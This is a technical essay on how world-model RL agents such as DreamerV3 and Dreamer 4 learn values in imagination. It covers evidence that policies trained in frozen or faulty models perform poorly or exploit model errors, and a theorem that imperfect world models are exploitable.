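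The critic learns to predict the return from each imagined state. If its target were only the sum of the 15 predicted rewards, it would miss everything that comes later. If it relied only on its own estimate of the next state, as the temporal-difference rule does, value would spread backwards slowly. DreamerV3 combines the two in a target called the lambda-return, which it computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

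Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward for the step out of state t, and v is the critic's current estimate. The continuation term cₜ is 1 if the model predicts that the episode will continue and 0 if it predicts an end. At the last imagined state, R equals v. Setting λ to 0 gives the temporal-difference target, and setting it to 1 gives the discounted sum of the predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate of the final state. DreamerV3 uses λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.997.

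Take the three-cell corridor again, with a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.9. Suppose the critic is new and values everything at 0, and the agent imagines walking to the end:

Last step: 1
Middle step: 0 + 0.9 × [0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1] = 0.855
First step: 0 + 0.9 × [0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.855] = 0.731

The correct values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. A single rollout gives the first cell a target of 0.731, whereas the temporal-difference rule needed three passes before any value reached that cell. But the rewards in this calculation are all predicted, so the targets would have been the same if the reward predictor had wrongly predicted a reward of 1 at the end of an empty corridor.

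The actor's update compares the lambda-return with the critic's estimate, R − v. The actor becomes more likely to take an imagined action in similar states if the return was higher than the estimate, and less likely if it was lower. In the corridor, the return for the first step to the right exceeded the estimate by 0.731. DreamerV3 scales down large differences so that the same settings work for games with very different scores. It also adds a small bonus for randomness to keep the actor exploring.

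When DreamerV3 plays the real game, it samples an action from the actor and does not look ahead. In Byrnes's account, the value function rates a plan and the agent then keeps or drops it. In DreamerV3, the critic does this rating only during training, so correcting the critic would not change the agent's behaviour until the actor had trained on the corrected values.

An agent's behaviour can decay while its learned values stay intact. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, a small study with three training runs, examined agents that had lost an earlier skill even though their rewards, values and dynamics were still intact. Further reinforcement learning in imagination did not restore the skill in any run, but training the actor to imitate the best of the agent's own imagined rollouts restored it in all three.

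### Following one reward from the game to the policy

In Minecraft, a player has to make a series of tools before mining a diamond. DreamerV3's reward function gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent obtains each of 12 items in an episode, from a log to the diamond. The agent therefore gets no further reward for gathering more logs.

Suppose the agent picks up iron ore. The recording now pairs a latent state with a reward of 1, and training moves the reward predictor's output for similar states towards 1. The predictor can already learn the wrong concept at this step. It may rely on the arrival of ore in the inventory, or on something that often accompanies it, such as a dark cave and a stone pickaxe in hand. Training favours the right feature only if the recordings contain cases where one occurs without the other.

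Minecraft should provide many of these cases, since an agent can spend a long time in caves without finding ore. DreamerV3's observations also include a count of every inventory item, so it doesn't have to work out from the picture whether it has ore. The standard version of CoinRun provides no such help, so DreamerV3's high score there is as ambiguous as MuZero's.

Byrnes worries that a value function may credit a real reward to the wrong concept. In DreamerV3, the same mistake can also happen earlier, in the reward predictor, because the critic learns mostly from predicted rewards. If the predictor wrongly associates reward with dark caves, the critic will value dark caves even if it learns correctly from the predictions.

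Imagined rollouts can also contain false predictions. The dynamics predictor may put ore where there would be none. The continuation predictor may fail to predict that falling into lava ends the episode, so the rollout includes rewards from after the agent would have died. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns that such errors can build up over a rollout and bias the agent's decisions.

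The critic then has to generalize, especially in Minecraft. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so a 15-step rollout covers less than a second of play, while an experienced human needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Rewards after the rollout affect the target only through the critic's estimate of the last imagined state's value.

Discounting also makes distant rewards count for little in the learned values. With γ at 0.997, a reward one minute away counts for about 3% of its size. The agent therefore values a log almost entirely for the rewards that soon follow, such as those for planks and sticks, and hardly at all for the diamond that the designers wanted.

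DreamerV3 can correct these errors in two ways. First, it also trains the critic on recorded play, using the rewards the agent actually received, with 0.3 times the weight given to imagined play. Second, the actor goes back into the game, which produces new recordings. If the actor enters an empty cave because the model falsely predicted ore, the recording will contain no reward, and training on it will adjust the predictions. As with MuZero, the agent is more likely to test an option it overrates than one it underrates.

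In the original environment, an episode ended as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before the diamond reached the agent's inventory, so many successes earned no reward. Hafner and colleagues discovered problems like this by having people play the game, and they removed the rule. All ten agents they trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. By the end of training, 0.4% of episodes produced one.

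### Which signals shape the world model

The world model learns from a task-independent signal, reconstructing the observation, and a task-specific one, predicting reward and value. To find out which matters more, Hafner and colleagues removed each in turn on 14 tasks. In one version, the reward predictor and critic still learned from the latent state, but their errors no longer changed how the model represented the world. In the other, the decoder's errors no longer changed that representation.

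Removing the reconstruction signal hurt performance much more than removing the reward and value signals. Those two signals improved performance further on only some tasks. DreamerV3 can therefore learn useful values on top of a representation that neither reward nor value has directly shaped. Byrnes's proposal depends on something like this being possible, because its world model learns by prediction and its value function has to work with whatever concepts result.

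Dreamer may not need to reconstruct its observations. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents Dreamer-CDP, a version that predicts its own internal representations instead of pixels. Earlier versions without a decoder consistently did worse on hard benchmarks, and Dreamer-CDP closes that gap. It also avoids a problem with reconstruction, which can make a model use its capacity on visual detail irrelevant to the task. Tests with distracting backgrounds, covered later, show how serious this problem can be.

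Learning to predict everything has mixed effects on alignment. A model that has to reproduce the whole observation is more likely than MuZero's to contain the intended concept, but also more likely to contain the wall, the cave and every other visible feature that could serve as a proxy. The ablation measured scores, so it does not show which of these features the critic used.

### World models trained without task reward

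Even with the reward signal blocked, reward influenced the model indirectly. The actor sought reward, so the recordings were full of situations that mattered for the task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) removed this influence too. Its agents used DreamerV3's design but explored to earn an intrinsic reward, a score that the agent computes for itself, such as its error in predicting what happens next.

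The experiments tested 24 intrinsic rewards. Nine encouraged curiosity, four favoured rarely visited situations, and eleven favoured actions with distinct and predictable effects. The task reward trained a separate reward predictor, actor and critic. These parts could read the latent state but could not change the world model or affect how the agent explored.

Keller and colleagues then had the separate actor attempt the task without any task-directed practice. They compared its score with that of an ordinary DreamerV3 agent trained on the task reward throughout.

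| Test | Exploration | Score relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tasks with simulated bodies, observed through joint states and similar measurements | 1 million steps | About 100% for many intrinsic rewards |
| Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, observed through images | 5 million steps | 51% for the best intrinsic reward |

They also collected experience in an environment where a simulated walker's task was to stand, then trained separate actors and critics in imagination to stand, walk and run. The best of these did as well or nearly as well as agents trained on each task directly. One world model could support three different reward functions, much as Byrnes imagines programmers putting whatever they like into the reward function slot.

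Transfer was less reliable in a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. With one intrinsic reward, the agent succeeded at the microwave task every time. But no intrinsic reward produced an agent that could open the hinged cabinet, and only one produced any success with the bottom burner.

Keller and colleagues think Craftax was harder because its achievements build on one another, so the model has to remember events and connect them with rewards over long periods. The agents may also have reached the later achievements too rarely for the reward predictor to learn from them. In either case, a value function can only learn from what the agent has experienced and its world model has kept.

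In a second experiment, the task reward could also change the world model. The agent kept the world model and its recordings, started with a new actor, critic and reward predictor, and practised Craftax for 500,000 steps. The best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one trained from scratch. An ordinary agent needed about 3.1 million steps to match it, although this comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration.

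The amount of imagined practice before this stage also mattered. On Craftax, raising it from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the agent's initial score but made the agent worse at learning from later experience. Raising it to 500,000 didn't improve the initial score further and harmed later learning considerably more. On the walker tasks, more imagined practice improved both the initial score and later learning.

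Keller and colleagues suggest that the Craftax agents became committed to what an incomplete model could predict. This resembles the path-dependence in values that Byrnes expects. But the actor, critic and reward predictor all differed between these agents, so the problem may have come from the actor's habits rather than from the values.

### Dreamer 4: learning without playing

DreamerV3 still had to play Minecraft to learn it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without interacting with the game during training. Dreamer 4 replaces DreamerV3's recurrent world model with a much larger transformer, the type of network used in most language models. One part of the new model compresses each video frame, and another predicts the next compressed frame from past frames and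 actions.

Dreamer 4 trains in three phases. First, the world model learns to predict video. Second, it gains a policy that imitates the human players and a reward predictor that learns from events marked in the recordings, such as crafting a pickaxe. Third, the policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts while the transformer stays fixed. A new value function learns from lambda-returns, as in DreamerV3.

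Two choices help keep the dynamics model from predicting success too readily. In the later phases, half of the data consists of sequences in which a player completes a task, and the dynamics model does not train on that half. The model also has no access to the current task, so its predictions can depend on the agent's actions but not on its task.

Hafner and colleagues tested the finished agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes in new Minecraft worlds. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which agents obtained each item. The first agent only imitated human players. The second also imitated them but used the pretrained world model, and Dreamer 4 added practice in imagination.

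| Item | Imitation only | Imitation with world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 95.7 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 95.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
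| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning from recorded data alone. Its 0.7% success rate is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3 had shorter episodes, simplified crafting commands and a readout of its inventory. Dreamer 4 saw only the screen and used a mouse and keyboard.

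AI agents can now do more in Minecraft than collect diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a group of agents, built on Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 model, that beat the game. But researchers still use the diamond task to compare world models. *Embodied Graph* (2026), for example, uses DreamerV3 as a baseline for an agent whose world model works from objects that a separate network identifies in the image.

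Dreamer 4's results with the iron pickaxe are better evidence about its values than its results with the diamond, which it obtained in only seven episodes. Imagined practice raised its success rate for the pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. During this practice, the value function was trained entirely on predicted rewards, without any real results of the agent's actions. Its estimates were still accurate enough to improve the agent's play in the real game.

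They did not need to be very accurate, however, because Dreamer 4's policy update uses only whether an imagined action did better or worse than expected, not by how much. The update also penalizes the policy for moving away from its imitation of human players, which should keep the policy close to situations that the data cover. MuZero's policy prior protects its search in a similar way.

Dreamer 4 also did not have to learn that logs eventually lead to diamonds. The researchers gave it a fixed list of 25 subtasks, such as mining ten logs or crafting a furnace, and its policy, rewards and values all depended on the current subtask. The results therefore show that it learned useful values for short tasks, but not whether it could learn to value early steps because they lead to a distant goal.

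Dreamer 4's world model simulated the game well enough for a human player to complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model tested. But it could draw on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the imagined inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. Crafting depends on what is in the inventory, so these errors could make the value function predict rewards that the agent would not get in the real game.

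All the recordings behind the diamond result included the players' actions, but the world model can also learn from video without recorded actions. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. The resulting model scored 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another, on a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is one trained with all of them.

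In another version of the test, the model had action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary world and saw two other realms, the Nether and the End, only in unlabeled video. It still scored 76% and 80% when predicting the effects of actions there. So a model can learn much of how a world works by watching, before it has any rewards.

Learning only from recordings can leave errors in an agent's learned values uncorrected. If DreamerV3 imagines ore in an empty cave, it can go there and find none. Dreamer 4 never acts in the environment during training, so a similar mistake can keep raising the value it assigns to the cave without the agent seeing evidence against it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of agents for robots and simulated worlds, notes more generally that real interaction can broaden an agent's data, while offline learning is limited to the data it already has.

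## Capable agents with unreliable world models

An agent can play a game well without having a world model that simulates the game well, even if it keeps checking that model against the real game, as DreamerV3 does. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained new policies entirely inside the finished world models of DreamerV3 and four other agents. These policies played the real game far worse than the original agents did.

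Like DreamerV3, the other four agents alternate between real play and practice inside their world models. The models in DreamerV3, TWISTER and STORM predict latent states. DIAMOND generates images of the screen with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in a few steps. Simulus predicts tokens, discrete codes that stand for parts of the image. Each agent learned from 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play.

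### New policies in frozen models

Lu and colleagues froze each agent's final world model and trained a new policy inside it from scratch. They used the agent's own learning procedure but gave the new policy no experience of the real game. Both the agent's original policy and the new one then played 20 real games of Pong. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

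| Agent | Original policy | New policy | Standard deviation across the new policy's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 0.3 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 12.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 7.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 8.3 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 0.0 |

STORM's original policy conceded two or three points a game, and its new policy lost every point. The scores of DIAMOND's new policy varied so much that it must have won at least one game.

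The researchers repeated the test on 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed about 17 days of computing per game.

| Agent | Games where the new policy scored lower | Same | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| TWISTER | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| Simulus | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| STORM | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Some losses were small. TWISTER's new policy, for example, kept 93% of the original score in Crazy Climber. Other losses were almost total, as in Boxing, where DreamerV3's score fell from 82.7 to −0.7. STORM's new policies scored exactly zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,800 points. A policy that does worse than random play has probably got stuck repeating a useless action.

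Lu and colleagues trained each original agent only once, and their standard deviations describe differences between games, not between training runs. Any single result could therefore be a fluke, although chance is unlikely to explain a drop in so many games. DreamerV3's collapse in Boxing is better evidence than its drop in Pong, because it was already losing at Pong before its model was frozen. Its score at that point was close to the published −4, but *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DIAMOND, lists a score of 18 for DreamerV3 with the same amount of play.

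### Vanishing balls

To see what was wrong with the models, Lu and colleagues had them generate sequences of 512 frames. A separate policy, trained in the real game, chose each action based on the last generated frame. All five models made visible errors. The ball vanished in one of DreamerV3's sequences, and the player's paddle vanished in one of DIAMOND's. TWISTER's ball and paddle interacted in impossible ways, Simulus's ball reversed direction for no reason, and STORM's paddle did not respond properly to the chosen actions.

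The sequences looked consistent when the agents' own policies were in control. Each of those policies had developed alongside its model, whereas the outside policy presumably moved the paddle in ways that were less common in the model's training data.

Errors like these can corrupt learned values. If the ball disappears on its way to the opponent, the model cannot correctly predict the point that a good shot should earn. Alonso and colleagues found a more direct example in IRIS, an earlier agent whose model predicts image tokens. In the game Asterix, an enemy in IRIS's imagined frames became a reward, then an enemy again, then a reward again. Only a few pixels changed, but they determined whether the agent should approach the object or avoid it.

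DIAMOND's frames showed no such flickering, but its model could still be wrong about unusual actions. Alonso and colleagues trained a larger version on recordings of the shooting game Counter-Strike, and people who played inside it could jump again in mid-air. The real game doesn't allow this, but players in the recordings rarely tried it.

### Extra training on the ball

Lu and colleagues suspected that the Pong models had learned too little about the ball because it is so small. A ball that covers 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image makes up about 0.1% of it, so leaving the ball out barely raises the average error. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in Hollow Knight, where STORM's model redrew the background accurately but left out the boss that the player had to fight.

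The repair that Lu and colleagues propose adds a term to the loss for the ball alone:

loss = image error + λ × (mean squared error over the ball's pixels) + other prediction errors

A separate image-segmentation network marks the ball's pixels in the recordings. The new term is an average over only those pixels, so the ball's small size no longer matters. λ sets the term's weight.

To test the repair, they trained each model three times with the term and three times without it, always on the same 100,000 steps of DIAMOND's play. They then trained an image-based policy inside every model with the same standard procedure. The table shows the policies' average scores in real Pong.

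| World model | Without the ball term | With the ball term |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The repair improved four of the five models, but even the best policies lost on average. It did not help STORM, whose main fault was that the paddle did not respond to actions, a problem that a sharper picture of the ball does not fix. In Simulus, the new term trained only the part that encodes images, not the part that predicts what comes next. Its policies improved, but its generated sequences looked no better.

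The gains also depended heavily on λ. Lu and colleagues tried three values for each model and kept the one that scored best in this same test, which probably inflates the gains. With λ ten times larger or smaller, DreamerV3's policies scored −21.0, worse than with no repair. The choice of recordings could matter even more. Without any repair, Simulus scored 1.0 when its model learned from STORM's play instead of DIAMOND's, a gain of almost 18 points.

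Zhang and colleagues tried another way of directing a model's attention to important objects. They marked the objects in a few frames, and a pretrained network tracked them and gave the world model a separate description of each. This raised STORM's Pong score from 18 to 21 and DreamerV3's from 8 to 13. These are scores for complete agents, so they don't show whether a new policy could learn inside the improved models. The frozen-model tests also contradict the paper's remark that DreamerV3 and STORM capture the dynamics of Atari games almost perfectly.

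Both methods need a person to say which objects matter. That is easy for a ball, but a rule such as how the ball bounces has no pixels of its own to mark.

### Models that work near the current policy

The original agents played well despite these models. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the model only has to generate useful practice close to what the current policy already does, while new recordings keep correcting it. If so, freezing the model partway through training should harm the agent, and the harm should be greater the earlier it is frozen. They froze the models at 50%, 75% or 100% of the normal training length, while the agents kept playing, recording and improving their policies until 150%.

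| Agent | Frozen at 50% | Frozen at 75% | Frozen at 100% | Never frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

The results only partly fit the explanation. Freezing the world model ruined DreamerV3 and harmed DIAMOND and TWISTER, but DIAMOND did worst when its model was frozen latest, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Simulus did better with a frozen model than with one that kept updating. Lu and colleagues report a single score for each setting, so some of these differences may be chance. They conclude that continual updating explains only part of the gap between agents and their models.

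STORM's final score supports the idea that its model works near a good policy. An agent that already played well still scored 20.0 after 50% more training with a frozen model, while a new policy trained from scratch in a finished STORM model scored −21.0. Training in the model could apparently maintain skilled play but not produce it from scratch. Similarly, Dreamer 4's policy started as an imitation of human players and then improved inside a frozen model.

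In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that an agent needs data from its own play. They trained DreamerV3 agents on 31 tasks, then trained a second set of agents on the same batches of recordings in the same order. The two sets differed only in their networks' random starting values, yet the second agents generally did worse. Their policies took them to places the first agents had seldom visited. In one maze, the recordings contained a median of 650 visits to each place on the first agent's path and 37 to each place on the second agent's path. In a related experiment, agents that learned from fixed recordings recovered most of the lost performance after adding about 6% of new data from their own play.

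A model's accuracy depends on its training data in much the same way. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Motion Simulator*, tested DreamerV3's model on a simulated running cheetah that took random actions. Over 16 steps, a model trained on the agent's own recordings had about 34 times the squared error of one trained on random actions. They also trained a policy with their own model, which had learned from random actions and received no further updates. The policy improved at first, but training collapsed once the policy's behaviour moved too far from the model's training data.

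### Representing the ball and predicting its path

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Xinyu Zhang, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of what these models represent. Zhang examined the internal activity of IRIS and DIAMOND on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong by training linear probes, which estimate a quantity such as the ball's position from a weighted sum of that activity. R² measures the probes' accuracy and is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for always guessing the average.

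In Pong, the best probes located the ball with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. In Breakout, they reached 0.85 and 0.81 for the ball's horizontal position but only 0.58 and 0.57 for its vertical position. Probes also predicted Breakout's paddle position and score almost perfectly, but so did a probe applied to the raw pixels. The raw-pixel probe failed completely on the ball, so the ball results are better evidence that the models had learned something.

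Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses this information by pushing the activity in one layer along the direction that the probe associated with the ball's position in Breakout. Larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the model uses the representation. But the experiment measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. Zhang reports no such intervention on DIAMOND.

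Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, applied a stricter test to a small model of two colliding discs. They edited the model's internal state once, then let it predict the next 12 steps unaided. Edits to a disc's velocity produced the intended path and passed every check in two of three newly trained models. Edits to its position passed the accuracy test, but so did random edits and no edit at all, so passing that test is not evidence that the position edits worked.

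Even if IRIS uses its representation of the ball, it could still simulate the ball badly. The probes read one frame at a time. In Breakout, probes of the image encoder alone gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, without using the part of IRIS that predicts future frames. To predict the ball's path, a model also needs the ball's velocity and the rule for how it bounces, and it has to carry this information from each imagined frame to the next.

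Small failures add up over a long sequence. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of keeping the ball at each step and never restores a ball it has lost. The ball survives in 37% of sequences after 100 steps, and in fewer than 1% after 512. A probe applied to real frames, which all contain the ball, would miss this fault. The score in Breakout may be a real example. Zhang could read it almost perfectly from IRIS, but Alonso and colleagues saw it change inconsistently in frames that IRIS generated. The two studies probably used different trained copies of IRIS.

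A model's representation can also weaken in unfamiliar situations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested transformers that predict driving routes. One trained on shortest paths reached its destination 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with the legal move it rated lowest, its success rate fell to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar test in which the model's internal representation of its position weakened after repeated forced detours. A probe that works well in familiar situations may therefore overstate what a model represents in unfamiliar ones.

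### Bad models and wrong goals

Newly recorded experience corrects an agent's model and critic mainly in the states its current policy visits. The agent's values may be accurate there and badly wrong a few unusual moves away. Its score would not reveal these errors, because the agent seldom makes those moves. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent's values rest on a sound model.

The failure of a retrained policy also doesn't show that it learned the wrong goal. A policy trained in a world model where the ball vanishes may value winning points just as the original did, but never have learned to return a shot. It may also have learned tricks that work only inside the model, a problem discussed in the next section. The world model is not always the only cause of failure. When Chen and colleagues gave their second agents exact copies of the first agents' world models throughout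 training, some still did much worse.

Testing the failed agent's critic on real screens, as in the coin example, would help show whether the failure comes from what the critic values. If the critic gives a higher rating when the ball is about to pass the opponent than when it is about to pass the agent's own paddle, it values the right outcome, and the failure must come from somewhere else. Lu and colleagues report scores and generated frames but not the critics' ratings, so their results can't answer this question.

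## Policies that exploit errors in a learned model

A policy trained in a faulty model may also learn tricks that work only because the model is wrong. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an influential example, in which an agent learned to play part of the video game Doom inside its own simulation.

### Fireballs that went out

In this part of the game, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

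Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model on them. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another predicted the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely in this simulated game by varying its parameters and favouring the versions that survived longest. The agent had no learned value function, so errors in one can't explain its failures.

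In some games during early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements put it out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

The model only roughly copied the game and couldn't track the number of monsters. The controller also received the model's hidden state as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, which makes it easier to find actions that push the simulation into a favorable state.

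### Why added randomness helped

The model predicts several possible next frames, each with a weight, and draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual formula raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.9 to a monster holding its fire and 0.1 to it shooting. At τ = 1, the monster shoots in 10% of draws. At τ = 1.15 this rises to about 13%, and at τ = 0.1 it falls to about one in 3.5 billion.

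Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

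Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the controllers with almost perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful. At τ = 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so nearly every policy looked perfect without needing a trick. The similar scores at τ = 0.50 suggest that much the same happened there. In these two rows, therefore, the model had stopped simulating the danger, which is a different fault from the fireball trick.

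At higher temperatures, the fireballs reappeared. Tricks also became harder to find, because a sequence of moves that depends on one exact response from the model stops working when the response varies. A policy that works across many versions of the simulation is more likely to work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) note in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the work, that the noisy simulation was harder than the game itself. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulation was too hard, and the average score in the real game fell, although scores also varied less.

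A designer who applied this remedy using only the imagined scores would have chosen the worst temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best.

### The right goal with a false prediction

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.4 or open a box that contains a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. The agent's model puts that probability at 0.6.

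| Policy | Value in reality | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure reward | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Open the box | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Of the two policies, the one that scores higher in the model scores lower in reality, which is how *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation. The agent will open the box even if its reward function is perfect and its value function correctly rates a full box at 1 and an empty one at 0, because it multiplies a correct value by a false probability. Opening a few boxes and learning from the results would correct the mistake, but changing what the agent values would not.

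The size of the model's error matters less than whether it changes the agent's choice. If the model put the probability at 0.39, it would overrate the box by almost a factor of two and the agent would still choose correctly, but at 0.41 the agent would choose wrongly.

In an agent like DreamerV3, the critic learns from the model's predictions, so it would also overrate the moment before the box opens. These false values can spread from imagined states that could never occur, as the next section explains.

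### Why almost every imperfect model is exploitable

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, along with all policies that differ from it only slightly. On such a set, a model is unexploitable only if it assigns every policy the same value or its ranking of the policies exactly matches their ranking in the real environment.

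A model that ranks policies differently could conceivably be wrong only about ties, giving two policies equal value when one is better, or different values when they are equal. The theorem is not true by definition, because it rules out this harmless kind of error. The Doom model at τ = 0.1 comes close to the other exception, a model in which all policies have the same value.

A policy can exploit even small errors in a model, as the following example shows. An agent visits two rooms, each with a lever that can give a reward of 1. The true probabilities of reward are 0.80 and 0.40, but the model estimates them as 0.76 and 0.44. The table compares two policies that pull the levers only some of the time.

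| Chance of pulling the first lever | Chance of pulling the second lever | Value in reality | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.592 | 0.603 |

The model correctly predicts that pulling either lever helps and that the first helps more, but it slightly misestimates their relative value, which is enough to reverse the ranking of some pairs of policies. The proof generalizes this result. If the direction of change that most improves a policy differs between the model and reality for any policy, then some small change to that policy improves it in one and worsens it in the other.

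The theorem still holds when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, or to the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

However, the theorem doesn't imply that an agent will end up with a bad policy. In the lever example, the best policy in the model is to pull both levers every time, which is also the best policy in reality. An exploitable model contains at least one reversed pair, but the harm depends on whether training or planning leads the agent to the worse policy in such a pair, and on how much worse it is.

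### Reward hacking and small sets of policies

An observer who sees only that an agent prefers one policy to another cannot tell whether the agent's model or its reward function is wrong. To construct a reward function that reproduces the mistaken preference, the paper counts how often each policy takes each action in each state, discounting later occurrences, and rewards whatever the wrongly preferred policy does more often.

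Errors in an agent's goal can produce some mistakes that errors about dynamics cannot. Suppose the designer rewards every press of a red button, but the agent's reward function rewards presses of a blue one, so the agent always presses blue. No false belief about what follows a press could explain why it prefers this to always pressing red, because the designer's reward function rewards every red press and no blue ones, wherever the presses lead.

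Limiting an agent to a short list of approved policies can help prevent it from exploiting errors in a reward function. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost any finite list, some imperfect but informative reward function never reverses the true order of any two policies. No such guarantee exists for world models. The paper's counterexample has three policies, one that earns a reward at every step, one that never does and one in between. Their ranking is the same under any transition rules, so no model can rank them differently from reality, either safely or unsafely.

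The counterexample disproves the guarantee, but it contains no exploitation, so it can't show that exploitation is common on short lists. The box example has only two policies, so it shows more simply that a short list doesn't prevent exploitation.

### How far ahead a model is safe

Some reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. A model is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed and the gap between them is larger than ε both in reality and in the model. In the box example both gaps are 0.2, so a designer who tolerates reversals of up to 0.2 would accept that model.

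For this version, there is a horizon within which the model is safe. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. No pair of policies is reversed by more than ε as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ H, where H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that still matter much after discounting. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, so γ is about 0.909. A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step is therefore safe to within 1 unit of return for an effective horizon of 11 steps.

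The paper's worst case shows where the limit comes from. An agent earns 1 for every step it stays on a ledge. One action is safe, and the other carries a 1% risk of a fall, after which the agent earns nothing. The model mistakes each action for the other. With an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10, so the mistake lowers the agent's expected return by exactly 1.

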